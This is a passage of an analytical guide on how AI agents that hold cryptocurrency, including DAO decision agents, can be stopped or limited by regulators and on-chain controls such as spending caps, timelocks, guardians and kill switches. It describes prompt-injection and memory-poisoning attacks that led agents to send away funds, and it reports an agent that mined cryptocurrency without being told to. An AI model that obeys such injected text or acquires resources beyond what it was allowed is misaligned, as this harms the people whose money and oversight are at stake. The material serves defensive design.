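The chance is 0.11 with a beta factor of 5% and 0.37 with a beta factor of 50%. Beta factors for equipment are probably too low for an agent that people are trying to stop, because equipment usually fails by accident, whereas a regulator is trying to reach all five hosts at once.

You can't work out how often all five hosts fail together just from how often two do. Lagos and Ávila compared six models of failure in which any two components had the same 20% overlap. In systems with 30 components, the average number lost in the first failure ranged from 1.2 to 6, depending on the model. Links between different needs, such as the hosts and the chip maker, matter less. In case C, if the chance of all five hosts failing together stays at 0.08, the answer must lie between 0.50 and 0.58, however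 the hosts and the chip maker are connected.

Backup models can share a weakness too. Allen and colleagues point out that different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, and that prompts written to defeat one model's safeguards can work on others. A message that tricks an agent's main model into giving away the agent's money might therefore also work on the backup.

Replacing lost hosts, by contrast, lowers the regulator's chance of success. A 0.6 chance of losing a host within a week corresponds to about 0.12 a day. If the agent can replace any lost host by the next day, the regulator needs all five hosts to cut the agent off on the same day. In case B, the chance of this during the week is about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. In case C, the regulator's chance stays at about 0.5, because the replacements need the same chip maker.

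The answer also depends on the deadline. If every host in case B insists on a court order and the court takes ten days, the regulator's chance this week is zero, although all five may drop the agent the week after. Prepayment can also cause a delay. In case A the agent pays its hosts daily, but if it had paid for a month in advance, a freeze would not switch off any servers this week. The chance of stopping it would then be about 0.08, as in case B, until the next bill fell due.

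Finally, the calculation covers only the copies that the inspector knows about. How much trouble an unknown copy causes depends partly on its wallet. Qu and colleagues describe three ways for an agent's copies to handle money:

- *One shared wallet*: a single freeze could cut off every copy's funds.
- *Separate wallets*: the regulator has to find and freeze each one.
- *Separate wallets and a common one*: each copy passes on part of its surplus to a wallet shared with the developer. Freezing the common wallet would cost the developer money but leave the copies running.

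They expect the arrangements with a shared wallet to appear early, because these let the developer profit from the copies. If that is right, the first agents to copy themselves may be easier to cut off than their number suggests, at least if they hold stablecoins.

### Four different outcomes

Even if the regulator gets all five hosts to switch the agent off, the customers may not get their money back. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* gives the example of an agent that launches a pyramid scheme, and mentions taking down the agent, taking down the contract, confiscating the funds and criminal recourse. These are separate outcomes, and each depends on different checks.

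| Outcome | Checks that bear on it | What it would take in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent's decisions | The computers, and the money that pays for them | All five hosts cut the agent off |
| Stopping the contract | The contract and the chain | Intervention by Ethereum's validators or users, such as a fork |
| Recovering the money | The money and the chain, and the contract for customers' deposits | The agent's key for its own ether, and a fork for ether stuck in the contract |
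| Punishing a person | The people the law can reach | Evidence against the woman who launched the agent |

An on-chain agent needs more than a ledger, so a ledger that nobody can shut down does not make the agent unstoppable. People who call these agents unstoppable often rely on the ledger's strength. Hu and Fangting, for example, write that an agent can outlive its owner on infrastructure "expressly designed so that no one can shut it down". Under the supplier rule, such a ledger has a probability of failing of 0, so its factor in the formula is 1 − 0, or 1. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the chance of stopping the agent in case A is still 0.91.

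Hu and Fangting accept that other parties have some power over ownerless agents. They compare these agents to an invasive species that nobody can eradicate, so control means restricting their access to outside services: websites delist an agent, stablecoin issuers freeze its money and oracle operators refuse to serve it. They call this "quarantine rather than culling". That describes well what people can do about a contract, but it understates what they can do about a model, because an agent that has lost its last server stops making decisions, at least until someone restarts it.

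The investment contract needs only Ethereum and people who send it transactions. Unlike the agent, it doesn't need a host, chip maker or stablecoin. After the agent's last server is switched off, the contract will still accept deposits and use them to pay earlier customers. Closing the scheme's website and warning the public might keep most new customers away, just as Tornado Cash lost users when companies stopped dealing with it. If the contract needed the agent's instructions to pay out, switching off the agent would instead trap the deposits. The inspector should therefore apply the supplier rule to the contract separately, before anyone switches off the agent.

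Adding hosts to keep the agent running also makes its money easier to seize or steal. In case B, all five hosts must act to stop the agent, but each host's machine holds a copy of the key, so an investigator or thief needs to break into only one. If the chance of extracting the key from each enclave is 0.05, the chance of getting it from at least one of the five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 0.23. With 20 hosts it would be 0.64, while the chance of getting all 20 to drop the agent would be almost zero.

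The regulator's two aims can also conflict. In case B, switching off every enclave before anyone has the key may also leave the victims unable to recover the ether, but waiting gives the agent more time to defraud people. In case A, the regulator may not have to choose, because some issuers can reissue frozen stablecoins to the victims.

Punishing the woman who launched the agent would not change any of these probabilities, because she kept no power over it. Stopping the agent would not clear her of legal responsibility. The inspector should record whether she repaired the agent, paid its bills or promoted the scheme after the launch, because Allen and colleagues conclude that the Tornado Cash prosecutions were based on maintaining the service rather than writing the contracts.

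Qu and colleagues also favour keeping the remedies apart. They want courts to be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds, while the people who enable or profit from its deployment remain liable. They worry that full legal personhood for the agent would let those people shift the blame onto it. A more limited legal status could require the agent to carry insurance or post a bond. A bond could compensate the customers in case B even if nobody found the key, but someone would have to make the developer post it before launch.

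## Decide how much a DAO should let a machine decide

A DAO can avoid some of these problems by giving a machine less to decide. Its members might use a language model only to summarise proposals, or let it spend the treasury without asking them. Other roles fall between these extremes and leave members with progressively less to do.

### Five roles

| Role | What the machine does | What members still decide |
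|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Shortens proposals and discussions | How to vote, and whether to read the original |
| Advising | Recommends a vote | Whether to follow the advice |
| Voting as a delegate | Votes with tokens that members have lent it | What instructions to give it, and when to take the tokens back |
| Setting parameters | Changes settings, such as an interest rate, within a range | Which settings, what range and whose software |
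| Spending the treasury | Chooses payments or trades | The goal, the budget and whether to replace the machine |

Even a summariser has some influence, because busy members may read nothing else. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental system that reduces a forum discussion to two scores, one for support and one for tone. If 40 members praised a proposal and one pointed out that it would pay the wrong address, the scores would look excellent, even though the one complaint matters more than all the praise.

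The same system can act as an adviser. It reads a proposal and recommends one option, with a written justification. A member is free to ignore the recommendation.

An AI delegate votes on behalf of token holders without asking them first. Capponi and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal for personalised AI voting agents in the Arbitrum DAO, but their own agent voted only in simulations of past decisions. Before counting any account as an AI delegate, an inspector should find out who can change its prompt and whether a person reads its votes before they are cast. A popular AI delegate could have great power, judging by Madhwal and colleagues' figures on the largest delegates.

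The lending protocol Aave has already let software change interest rates and other settings without a vote each time, and one of those changes went badly wrong in March 2026.

The best-known example involving spending is ai16z, an investment DAO that started on Solana in October 2024 and presented an AI agent modelled on Marc Andreessen as its fund manager. As with Truth Terminal, the publicity doesn't show what the machine controlled. An inspector should put ai16z in the last row of the table only after finding out who held the fund's key and whether a person could refuse a trade before the software signed it.

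The order of the roles is only a rough guide to their power. Advice that everybody follows can matter more than a delegate with 100 tokens, and a program that only sets a price can do more damage than one with a small budget. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into assistive, semi-automatic and automatic, but those labels also leave out what is at stake, so an automatic summariser may be much safer than a semi-automatic treasurer.

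### What the DAO-AI study measured

Capponi and colleagues tested their system on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum. For each proposal, the software collected the text, the forum discussion, the pattern of votes, market data and the results of similar proposals. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then had to pick the option that would do most for the DAO's long-term growth. Its choice matched the final outcome in 92.5% of cases, compared with an average of 76.6% for people who had voted at least five times.

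The study also measured voters' agreement with the model, both by tokens and by headcount. Suppose three members with 900 tokens in total vote yes, and seven members with 100 tokens in total vote no. If the model picks yes, it matches the outcome, and its agreement is 90% by tokens but 30% by headcount. Averaged over all the proposals, both measures were about 91%.

The comparison with people is unreliable. The human figure is an average over voters who chose which votes to take part in, so anyone who voted only on disputed proposals would look like a poor judge. In the study's second comparison, the model has a median score of 0.99 and a mean of 0.912, while people have a median of 0.96 and a mean of 0.908. But the human figures are identical to the model's headcount scores elsewhere in the paper, so they seem to be a mistake.

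Even if the comparison were sound, 92.5% would not be good evidence of judgement, because most of the votes were lopsided. In the median vote, the winning option had 99% of the voting tokens. If 93% of a DAO's proposals pass, a program that always votes yes will match 93% of the outcomes without reading anything. Capponi and colleagues don't report how such a program would have done on their proposals, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the model did better.

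Their breakdown suggests that the model was inclined to approve proposals. It matched the outcome of 99.1% of two-option proposals that called for a change to the protocol, but only 63.7% of those that didn't.

Close votes are a harder test. The model matched the outcome in 54.2% of the 156 votes where the winning option had no more than 60% of the tokens. It matched 58.1% of the 118 two-option votes in this group, but someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The researchers may have recorded some outcomes wrongly. The average winning share in the group was 37%, which is hard to explain when three-quarters of the votes had two options, even allowing for abstentions.

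Another objection is that the model could see how the vote was going, but this explains little of its overall score. Its prompt told it to choose independently but also to consider the running tally and the mood of the forum, and anyone who copies the leader late in a vote will usually be right. When the researchers withheld the tallies and the discussion, the model changed its choice on only 134 proposals, and its agreement fell to 91.7%. Most outcomes were apparently predictable from the proposals themselves. The paper doesn't include this test for close votes, where a tally would help most, and the model may have learned the results of some older proposals in training.

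Capponi and colleagues also looked at the DAOs' token prices. For most types of proposal, the price rose after 46% to 52% of the options the model chose and 46% to 48% of those the DAOs adopted. They take this as a sign that the model's decisions made economic sense, but the two figures could hardly differ because the model and the DAOs chose the same option more than nine times out of ten. In the smallest group, multiple-choice proposals that called for no change, the figure was 32% for the model and 47% for the DAOs.

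GPT-4o mini is well out of date, and a newer model might judge proposals much better. But this test would not show it, because a model loses a point when it correctly opposes a bad proposal that passes. A more useful test would have models predict something that people can check later, such as whether a grant recipient will finish the work, and compare their predictions with those of human delegates and of a program that always says yes. Xia and colleagues' 2026 survey of 118 papers found only "isolated works" on AI taking part in blockchain governance.

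### The Aave price failure

Aave DAO governs a service that lends cryptocurrency against collateral. Its members had already let risk companies make small changes to the service's settings without a vote. In November 2025, they approved *Chaos Risk Agents*, a framework for automating more of these changes. Chaos Labs, a company the DAO paid, ran software that computed new settings, including interest rates, borrowing limits and caps on the price of some collateral. Smart contracts called agents then checked each new setting against rules, such as a minimum delay or a permitted range, and applied those that passed. The DAO kept control of the agents' permissions and could reject updates. Members cast 687,360 tokens in favour of the framework and none against, so a program that always votes yes would have matched the result.

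The failure involved wstETH, a token from the staking service Lido. Each wstETH is worth slightly more ether every day because it collects staking rewards. Aave caps the exchange rate it will accept, so that an attacker who inflates the rate can't borrow too much against the token:

Highest accepted rate = stored rate + permitted growth per second × seconds since the stored date

On 10 March 2026, the agent made its first update. According to *Post-Mortem*, the company's account, it went wrong as follows:

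1. The software meant to store the rate from seven days earlier, about 1.2282 ether, together with that date.
2. The contract still held a rate of 1.1572 and allowed an increase of at most 3% every three days, so the new rate could be no higher than 1.1919.
3. The software stored 1.1919, but with the date from seven days earlier, as if that had been the true rate then.
4. The contract added a week's growth and arrived at a cap of 1.1939. The real rate was about 1.229, so Aave now valued wstETH about 2.85% too low.

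Some borrowers had very little margin. If Aave valued a borrower's collateral, after its safety discount, at $102 for every $100 owed, the error cut that value to about $99. Aave then allowed liquidators, mostly automated traders, to repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount.

Liquidators repaid about $26.6 million of debt for 34 accounts within two minutes. The borrowers lost much less than that, because they no longer owed the debt. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) puts their loss at about $1.03 million. Of this, $761,000 was extra collateral that liquidators took because of the false price, and the rest was the liquidators' bonuses. Aave itself incurred no bad debt.

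The DAO's authorisation had taken effect only about two hours before the update. Rekt's *Aave*, by an anonymous author, reports that the agent applied the update one block after receiving it, with no human review, so the DAO's power to reject updates did not help. Chaos Labs paused further updates after about an hour and a half, then corrected the price by hand with another company, BGD Labs, just over four hours after the error. While they worked, they cut the limit on borrowing wstETH to a single token.

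The contract had enforced its 3% limit as written. The limit was meant to stop a compromised operator from raising the cap too quickly, but it also stopped the software from storing the right rate. No rule checked whether the stored rate and date belonged together. A DAO can set a sensible limit on each setting and still allow a harmful combination of values.

*Post-Mortem* blames the configuration, not the design. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a reply from another risk company that the DAO paid, blames the software, because the 3% limit was public and never changed. A trial run on a copy of the blockchain or a comparison of the new cap with the current rate would have exposed the error. LlamaRisk had an interest in making this argument because it was asking for the power to co-sign updates. But the argument is sound, and Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the oracle and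 promised to add that comparison. Rekt relays a report that the software had submitted a similar mismatch a month earlier, before anyone had connected the agent.

Members of the DAO also disagreed about who should pay. TokenLogic's *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed refunding the borrowers about 513 ether. The DAO had recovered some of this from a company that assembles Ethereum's blocks and from its own liquidation fees. BGD Labs negotiated a further return from a trader, leaving the DAO with a net cost of about 317 ether. One delegate supported the refund but wanted Chaos Labs to repay the DAO, arguing that a supplier has no financial reason to be careful if the treasury always covers its mistakes.

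In April, Chaos Labs left Aave, citing losses on the contract and disagreement over how to manage risk. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) records that Chaos Labs' oracles published nothing after 8 April. LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the protocol's main developer, took over the settings, changing them by hand through a wallet that needs both their signatures. The DAO had lost much of its automation because one supplier owned the software. In May, members renewed LlamaRisk's contract on the basis that it would build automation that the DAO owns and others can verify.

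None of the accounts mentions a language model. The software followed Chaos Labs' algorithm, so it had little decisional autonomy, even though members no longer made the decision themselves. The failure is better evidence about what happens when a DAO applies a machine's output without review than about the quality of AI's judgement.

### Neglect, insiders and shared mistakes

Supporters of machine decision-makers begin by arguing that people do the job badly. Capponi and colleagues note that voter turnout in DAOs is often well below 10%, while software can read every proposal.

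Aave's own records support them. The wstETH rate had gone more than a year without an update, and Chaos Labs points out that regular updates would have kept the gap from growing so wide. In April, LlamaRisk (2026) listed 21 other price caps that were between 118 and 810 days old. On Ethereum, the cap for sUSDe, a token that earns interest on a dollar stablecoin, had drifted to 52% above the real rate. People had left that cap unchanged for 458 days, far longer than the four hours the software's mistake lasted. An attacker who managed to inflate the sUSDe rate could have borrowed far more than the collateral was worth.

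A machine might also be less corruptible. According to Rekt, addresses linked to Aave Labs helped to approve the company's own budget by 622,300 tokens to 497,100, and Marc Zeller, the founder of a rival service provider, calculated that the proposal would have failed without their votes. A model isn't paid by the company and has no tokens to sell. But people with those interests would still outvote it, and the person who writes its prompt may share them. Members can read a published prompt but not a human delegate's private motives, which is an advantage if they can also verify that the agent uses the prompt.

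The main argument against letting machines decide is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose eleven delegates each have a 10% chance of misjudging a proposal. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 votes. If all eleven run the same model with similar prompts, they will probably make the same errors, and the majority will be wrong in close to one vote in ten. Members who spread their votes among these delegates may therefore be little safer than if they had chosen only one.

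Whoever supplies an agent's information can also influence its vote. A proposal becomes part of the prompt of every agent that reads it, so its author could include instructions that a human reader would ignore or never see. DAO-AI counts positive and negative comments, so someone with a few hundred fake forum accounts could change the count. The attacks on agents' memories that Allen and colleagues describe worked against agents built with ElizaOS, a framework from the developers of ai16z.

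Critics add that a machine loses nothing when it is wrong. Ethereum's *ERC 8033*, a draft standard for groups of agents that answer questions, offers a partial remedy. Each agent must stake a bond and submit a scrambled version of its answer before any agent reveals one, so they can't copy each other. The operator would normally supply the bond, so a penalty would fall on someone who can improve the agent. But a contract can only penalise a wrong answer if there is a way to establish the right one, which is often impossible for questions such as whether a DAO should fund a project. The argument about Aave's refunds also suggests that human suppliers don't always pay for their errors, so replacing them with machines may change less than critics expect.

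### The engine and the steering wheel

In a 2025 essay, Buterin suggested using AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. Many models compete to answer a very large number of small questions, such as how much each software project has contributed to Ethereum. A human jury carefully considers a small sample of these questions, and the models whose answers best match the jury's get the most influence over the rest. This lets human values guide decisions on far more questions than people could read.

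This approach suits decisions that a DAO makes in bulk and where small errors are acceptable. It would not have saved Aave's borrowers, because the liquidations took two minutes, which was too fast for anyone to intervene. That update needed an automatic check before it took effect.

A DAO can therefore delegate more where a short program can check each answer. For example, a contract can check a price cap by comparing it with the current rate. Setting the cap doesn't need a language model, though. Xia and colleagues observe that each step from fixed rules towards language models has made agents more capable but harder to verify. That is a good reason to use a fixed rule wherever one is enough.

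No formula can check whether a project deserves a grant of 500 coins. Members could let a model sort the applications, then read a random sample and every large request themselves. Letting a machine spend the treasury freely is hardest to justify, because the DAO may be unable to recover a mistaken payment, and a model's ability to match the outcomes of old votes is no evidence that it can invest well.

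Groups that mix people and machines also need a record of who decided what, and ERC-8436, a proposed Ethereum standard, would provide one. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reports that the standards repository accepted it as a draft on 14 October 2026. The standard covers group decisions by AI agents, people or contracts, with procedures for voting and appeals. Two registries would record the group's policies, the issues before it, the ballots and the results.

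Each contract that relies on a result would have to enforce it, because the registries would not carry out any decision. This separation lets a DAO record a machine's vote without giving the machine access to the treasury, but it also means an appeal helps only if the contract waits for it. A contract that pays as soon as the result appears will have sent the money before anyone can object.

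## Set limits on what the machine can do

A DAO can write "never pay out more than $50,000 a day" into an agent's prompt, but this won't protect the money if an outsider can get the model to ignore it. In May 2026, an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X that tricked two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into sending away 3 billion tokens worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The attacker never obtained the wallet's private key.

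Allen and colleagues argue that AI developers mostly try to make the model itself safe, and that this won't be enough once agents control money and infrastructure. A smart contract can reject a forbidden payment whatever the model outputs. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) ranks agents by how tightly such rules restrict them. At the lowest level, the agent has a private key and can sign anything. At the next level, rules on the blockchain limit which functions it can call and how much it can spend. Above that, separate software also simulates and checks each transaction before the agent can sign it.

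Suppose a DAO with a $5 million treasury wants an agent to pay suppliers and trade. The DAO can add controls one at a time, starting with the account.

### A separate account

The DAO can give the agent its own account and put only enough money for a few days in it. The blockchain enforces this limit, because a signature from one account can't move coins that belong to another. If the account holds $300,000 and nobody refills it, a thief who takes over the agent can steal at most that amount.

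The separation fails if the DAO links the two accounts. A program that tops up the agent's account whenever it runs low would let the thief take the rest of the treasury. A token allowance could do the same, because it is a permission stored in a token's contract that lets one account withdraw tokens from another. The agent's account also shouldn't own any of the DAO's contracts, since its key would then be an admin key.

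Some DAOs leave the money in the treasury and let a manager use a key to send the treasury contract a limited set of instructions. The money's safety then depends on those limits.

### A list of permitted actions

The DAO behind ENS, a naming service on Ethereum, already limits a human manager this way. The firm karpatkey, also known as kpk, manages the DAO's endowment under a policy that the members vote on. A contract called the Roles Modifier enforces the policy. As kpk explains, the contract checks each transaction's inputs against the permitted addresses, functions and conditions, and rejects any transaction that fails.

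The policy in ENS's *Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions* let karpatkey, the endowment's manager, sell 16 tokens on certain exchanges but buy only seven, all stablecoins or forms of ether. Karpatkey therefore couldn't use those exchanges to put the endowment into an obscure token. The contract that enforces this policy could also limit an AI agent, because it checks only the transaction, not the reasoning behind it.

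A list can be too broad. If it permits a trade but doesn't restrict who receives the proceeds, the agent can send them to a stranger. A listed contract can also become dangerous if someone with an admin key replaces its code.

Overlapping rules can also leave a gap. Under *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, an action goes through if any one of the agent's policies allows it. A generous emergency policy would override a strict everyday one while both were active. The protocol requires a person to approve any change that broadens an agent's permissions. That rule addresses a weakness in the Morse code case. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the wallet held a membership token that had expanded its transfer privileges. Strangers can loosen a wallet's limits if they can send it such a token.

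Contracts are also poorly suited to decisions that need judgement. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says that a rule can check whether a supplier is on a list, but deciding whether the supplier is suitable usually takes software outside the blockchain. It recommends keeping the hard limits close to the wallet, where they are easier to enforce, although on-chain rules can be rigid, expensive and too public for some institutions. Outside software protects the money only if the account cannot pay without its approval. Otherwise, a thief with the agent's key can bypass the software.

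### Spending caps

The Roles Modifier can also enforce a spending cap. Gnosis Guild's *Allowances* explains that the DAO sets how much allowance to add in each period and how much unused allowance can build up. Each payment reduces the allowance, and the contract rejects any payment larger than what remains. A cap of $1,000 a day would have stopped the agent Lobstar Wilde's mistaken $450,000 tip.

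The DAO can require a person to co-sign payments above a certain size. Marino and Juels also suggest a signature from a more trusted agent. They want researchers to study how an agent might deceive people into approving payments without thinking.

Trading is harder to cap. If an agent exchanges $1,000 of ether for tokens worth $990, it has spent $1,000 but lost only $10. A cap that counted the full $1,000 would soon stop ordinary trading, while one that ignored trades would let the agent swap its ether for worthless tokens. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) caps the loss instead:

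Loss = fall in the wallet's value − payments to approved recipients

Loss ≤ s × V + f

Here V is the value the agent gives up in trades, s is the share it may lose, and f is a small fixed amount. If s is 1% and f is $5, a $1,000 trade may lose up to $15. An agent could obey this rule and still slowly ruin the DAO. If it traded all its money 100 times and lost 1% each time, it would end up with about 37% of what it started with. The paper therefore adds a budget for total loss across a session. Both limits depend on accurate prices, and the rule allows for price errors only up to a set percentage.

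### Timelocks

A timelock contract records an approved action and blocks it until a set time has passed. The DAO might let the agent pay regular suppliers immediately but delay payments to new addresses by two days. Spectra's *Access Control / Permissions* describes a similar division in investment vaults, where managers can take pre-approved actions immediately but time-locked actions also need a guardian's verification.

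The delay helps only if somebody reads the queue and can cancel what is in it. It does not affect actions that skip the queue, so a thief might avoid the delay by splitting one large payment into many small ones.

Timelocks can also delay repairs, as happened at the lending protocol Moonwell. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, the protocol had the wrong price for cbETH, a token that represents staked ether. The firm Anthias Labs noticed within four minutes and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. But correcting the price required a vote and a timelock that together took five days, while liquidations continued. Borrowers lost about 1,096 cbETH, and the protocol was left with $1.78 million in bad debt.

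A DAO can reduce this problem by delaying only the changes that give an agent more power. Changes that restrict the agent can take effect as soon as members approve them.

### Guardians

A guardian is a person or small group who can pause the agent but can't make it do anything. The contract enforces this by accepting pause commands only from the guardian's address. People interviewed by Hu and colleagues proposed versions of the role, including human counsellors who veto risky actions and a group of keyholders who can freeze an agent.

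The guardian may be asleep, lose the key or take a bribe to do nothing. A guardian can also abuse the pause, for example by refusing to lift it until the DAO pays. The DAO can limit that threat by making each pause expire after ten days unless members extend it.

Pausing everything may also cost the DAO money. If the agent has borrowed against the DAO's ether and the price falls, the agent may need to add collateral quickly to avoid liquidation. A well-designed pause would block new trades and payments but still let the agent repay loans or add collateral.

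Allen and colleagues suggest adding automatic circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast. These work at any hour, but a patient thief can stay just below the threshold. A rival might also trigger one to stop the agent at a bad moment.

### Revocation by vote

Members can end the arrangement by voting to remove the agent's permissions, and the permissions contract enforces the result as long as only the DAO can edit it. But a vote can leave some access in place. When ENS adopted a new version of the Roles Modifier, it kept the old one active to avoid disrupting the manager's work, and left disabling it to a later proposal, *Endowment permissions to karpatkey*. It also needed separate transactions to cancel outdated token allowances. Until the old version was disabled, revoking only the new permissions would not have fully cut off the manager.

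An agent may also have delegated work to other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, cites a warning that stopping an agent may require action against each of its sub-agents. In that framework, the sub-agents' credentials derive from the main agent's, so revoking the main credential cancels them all. A DAO could do something similar by making every sub-agent draw on one shared allowance. Cancelling the allowance wouldn't recover money the main agent had already sent them.

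### Control over updates

The developer may replace the model after the members approve it. If the agent runs in an enclave, the members can prevent this by having the DAO's voting contract control the key service's list of approved software fingerprints. Each fingerprint has to cover the prompt, the model's weights and the surrounding program. Members also have to remove old versions from the list, or a host could restart one with a known flaw.

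This doesn't work if the agent uses a model on an AI company's servers, because the company can change the model without asking the DAO. In that case, the members can only test the agent regularly and lower its limits if it gets worse.

They also need to understand what they are approving, which is difficult with a trading agent. If the developer publishes its strategy, other traders can predict its trades and profit at the DAO's expense. If the developer keeps the strategy secret, insiders can do the same. Allen and colleagues call this the "CoinAlg Bind", after collective investment algorithms. They also describe a way to check secret code, in which a second language model inspects it inside an enclave and an attestation ties the verdict to the code's fingerprint. It is still an open question whether code with a hidden backdoor could pass the audit.

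Even someone with full control over an agent's updates doesn't control what it picks up while it is running. A developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues described how people got a Spore.fun agent to treat "Betty's token" as its own, without any change to its software, by filling its X feed with posts about the token.

### How much the DAO can lose

Suppose the agent can pay up to $50,000 a day from the treasury, and a thief takes it over just after the daily cap resets. The members need one day to notice and five to vote, and the timelock adds two more. In those eight days, the thief can take $400,000. If a guardian pauses the agent on the second day, the thief can take only $100,000.

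The other rows of this table each change one detail of the case without a guardian.

| Arrangement | Daily caps the thief can spend | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, then timelock | 8 | $400,000 |
| Guardian pauses within the second day | 2 | $100,000 |
| Revocation skips the timelock | 6 | $300,000 |
| Theft begins just before a reset | 9 | $450,000 |
| Unused allowance can build up to $200,000 | 11 | $550,000 |
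| Five tokens, each with its own cap | 40 | $2,000,000 |

The extra cap in the fourth row arises when the whole allowance resets at a fixed time, as in MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions reference*. A thief can then spend $50,000 just before the reset and another $50,000 just after it. *AESP* avoids this by counting what the agent has spent over a rolling period, such as the previous 24 hours.

Lowering the cap is often the simplest way to reduce the risk. At $20,000 a day, losses over the same eight days would be at most $160,000, even without a guardian. A separate account also limits losses if the members are slow to vote. An account with $300,000 and no top-ups would be empty after six days of spending at the original cap, however long the vote took.

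### Harm that a cap does not cover

These figures cover only money that leaves through capped payments. In the Aave failure, the software caused losses by changing a price setting, without making any payment.

Suppose a DAO runs a lending service and lets an agent decide how much customers can borrow against a certain token. The agent raises the limit from 70% to 95% of the token's value, and customers borrow $2 million against about $2.1 million of collateral. If the token then falls by 10% before anyone can sell it, the collateral is worth about $105,000 less than the loans. The agent has spent only a transaction fee, so its daily spending cap does not prevent this shortfall.

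The DAO can restrict such a setting to a narrow range and limit how often the agent can change it, though a limit of this kind did not prevent the Aave failure. Before permitting an action, the DAO should estimate the largest loss the action could cause to anyone, not just how much the agent would pay out.

Some dangerous transactions cost nothing when the agent makes them. For example, an agent might give a stranger a token allowance or ownership of a contract, and the stranger could take the money a month later. *Proof-Gated Signing* has separate rules against both. Allen and colleagues consider it an open research question which safety rules a blockchain can enforce on agents.

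### The kill-switch dilemma

Developers seal agents in enclaves so that investors don't have to trust a person with the money. A kill switch makes investors trust whoever controls it, and Hu and colleagues write that it "defeats the purpose of trustlessness". But without one, the enclave also keeps people from stopping a model that makes bad decisions. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said it is very difficult to have a kill switch inside an enclave unless someone builds it in, so a DAO has to choose before launch.

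The dilemma is less severe if the switch can only stop the agent. The switch's holder then can't take the money, so investors remain protected against theft. They still have to trust the holder not to profit from stopping the agent, for instance by betting against its token first. Leaving out the switch doesn't entirely remove that risk, because the companies that host the agent can also turn off its machines.

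A DAO can also let its members vote on whether to use the switch, which spreads the trust among many people instead of placing it in one. But a vote may take days, and a few large delegates may control the result.

According to one of Spore.fun's developers, its server automatically stopped running any agent whose market value fell for two weeks. Nobody had to agree that the agent had misbehaved, but the rule measured popularity rather than harm. A fraudulent agent with a rising token would have kept running, while someone with enough tokens could have shut down a harmless agent by selling them. A DAO could instead stop its agent if the account loses 10% of its value in a day, though it would need reliable prices. Somebody also has to choose the rule, and Spore.fun's developers kept a manual off switch as well.

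The DAO could also make the agent's permission expire unless members renew it. The contract would reject any transaction after the expiry date, so members would not have to act to stop the agent. With weekly renewal and a cap of $50,000 a day, a thief could take at most $350,000 before the permission expired, even if nobody noticed the theft. The protection fails if members renew without checking the account, or if the agent controls enough votes to renew its own permission.

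Expiry, with a guardian for emergencies, seems the best default for an agent that spends a treasury. Expiry protects the money even when members aren't paying attention, which is common in DAOs. It is less suitable for an agent whose sudden absence would hurt other people, such as one that sets prices for a lending service.

### Blockchains as a means of control

Some people believe that blockchains can make AI agents easier to control. Tricia Wang, who leads the Advanced AI Society, argues that people can't approve trillions of machine transactions, so machines will have to do the checking (Roberts, 2026, *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'*). She doesn't want to rely on AI companies or a single outside evaluator for this. Her group proposes what it calls "proof of control", which uses decentralised tools to make agents prove they are authorised to do what they do and to prevent them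 from falsifying their logs.

The Linux Foundation, a major supporter of open-source software, hosts the first version of the group's standard. Many of the group's members come from the cryptocurrency industry and have an interest in promoting that industry's technology, though the group's advisers include the security expert Bruce Schneier. Roberts gives no results from using the standard.

A smart contract that keeps running as written can restrain an AI agent as well as protect it. If an account has a daily withdrawal cap of $50,000 that only the members can change, nobody can take more than that in a day by persuading the agent or stealing its key. The cap works even if the members don't understand the model or can't predict what it will do.

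This assumes that the contract has no exploitable flaws, and AI is getting better at finding them. Allen and colleagues mention a benchmark in which AI agents designed attacks that would have taken more than $4.6 million from smart contracts. That is a good reason to keep the contract short enough for auditors to check thoroughly.

The more basic problem is that the limits apply only to that account. An agent can create another address without anyone's permission, and the DAO's cap won't cover money it earns or receives there. Marino and Juels therefore distinguish between agents whose developers give them access to cryptocurrency and agents that learn to get it themselves. The Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency without being told to suggests the second kind is possible. Developers would have to test for this ability before release, because a wallet limit can't detect it.

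Limits on an account also don't affect what an agent posts online or make its model safer. Allen and colleagues note that decentralisation does not inherently strengthen a model's guardrails. A DAO can protect its own treasury with these limits, but a regulator can't use them to restrain an agent whose developer never accepted them.

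## Check whether members can use their powers in time

Several of these limits work only if members act. Someone has to cancel a suspicious payment while the timelock is running, or vote to remove the agent's permissions. A DAO that relies on such a right should ask:

1. Would members notice that the machine had gone wrong?
2. Would they understand what it had done?
3. Could they gather enough votes to overrule it?
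4. Could they do so before the harm was complete?

A single "no" is enough to make the right useless in an emergency.

### Whether members notice

In October 2023, an attacker used a governance vote to steal the funds of Synthetify, a project on Solana. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attacker bought enough voting tokens to hold more than the three biggest holders, then submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to see whether anyone was watching. Each vote lasted seven days, and nobody else took part. The attacker then submitted another proposal containing hidden code that withdrew the DAO's money, and it passed unopposed.

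Synthetify's DAO had been inactive for most of a year, so it is an extreme case. But few tokens vote in busier DAOs either.

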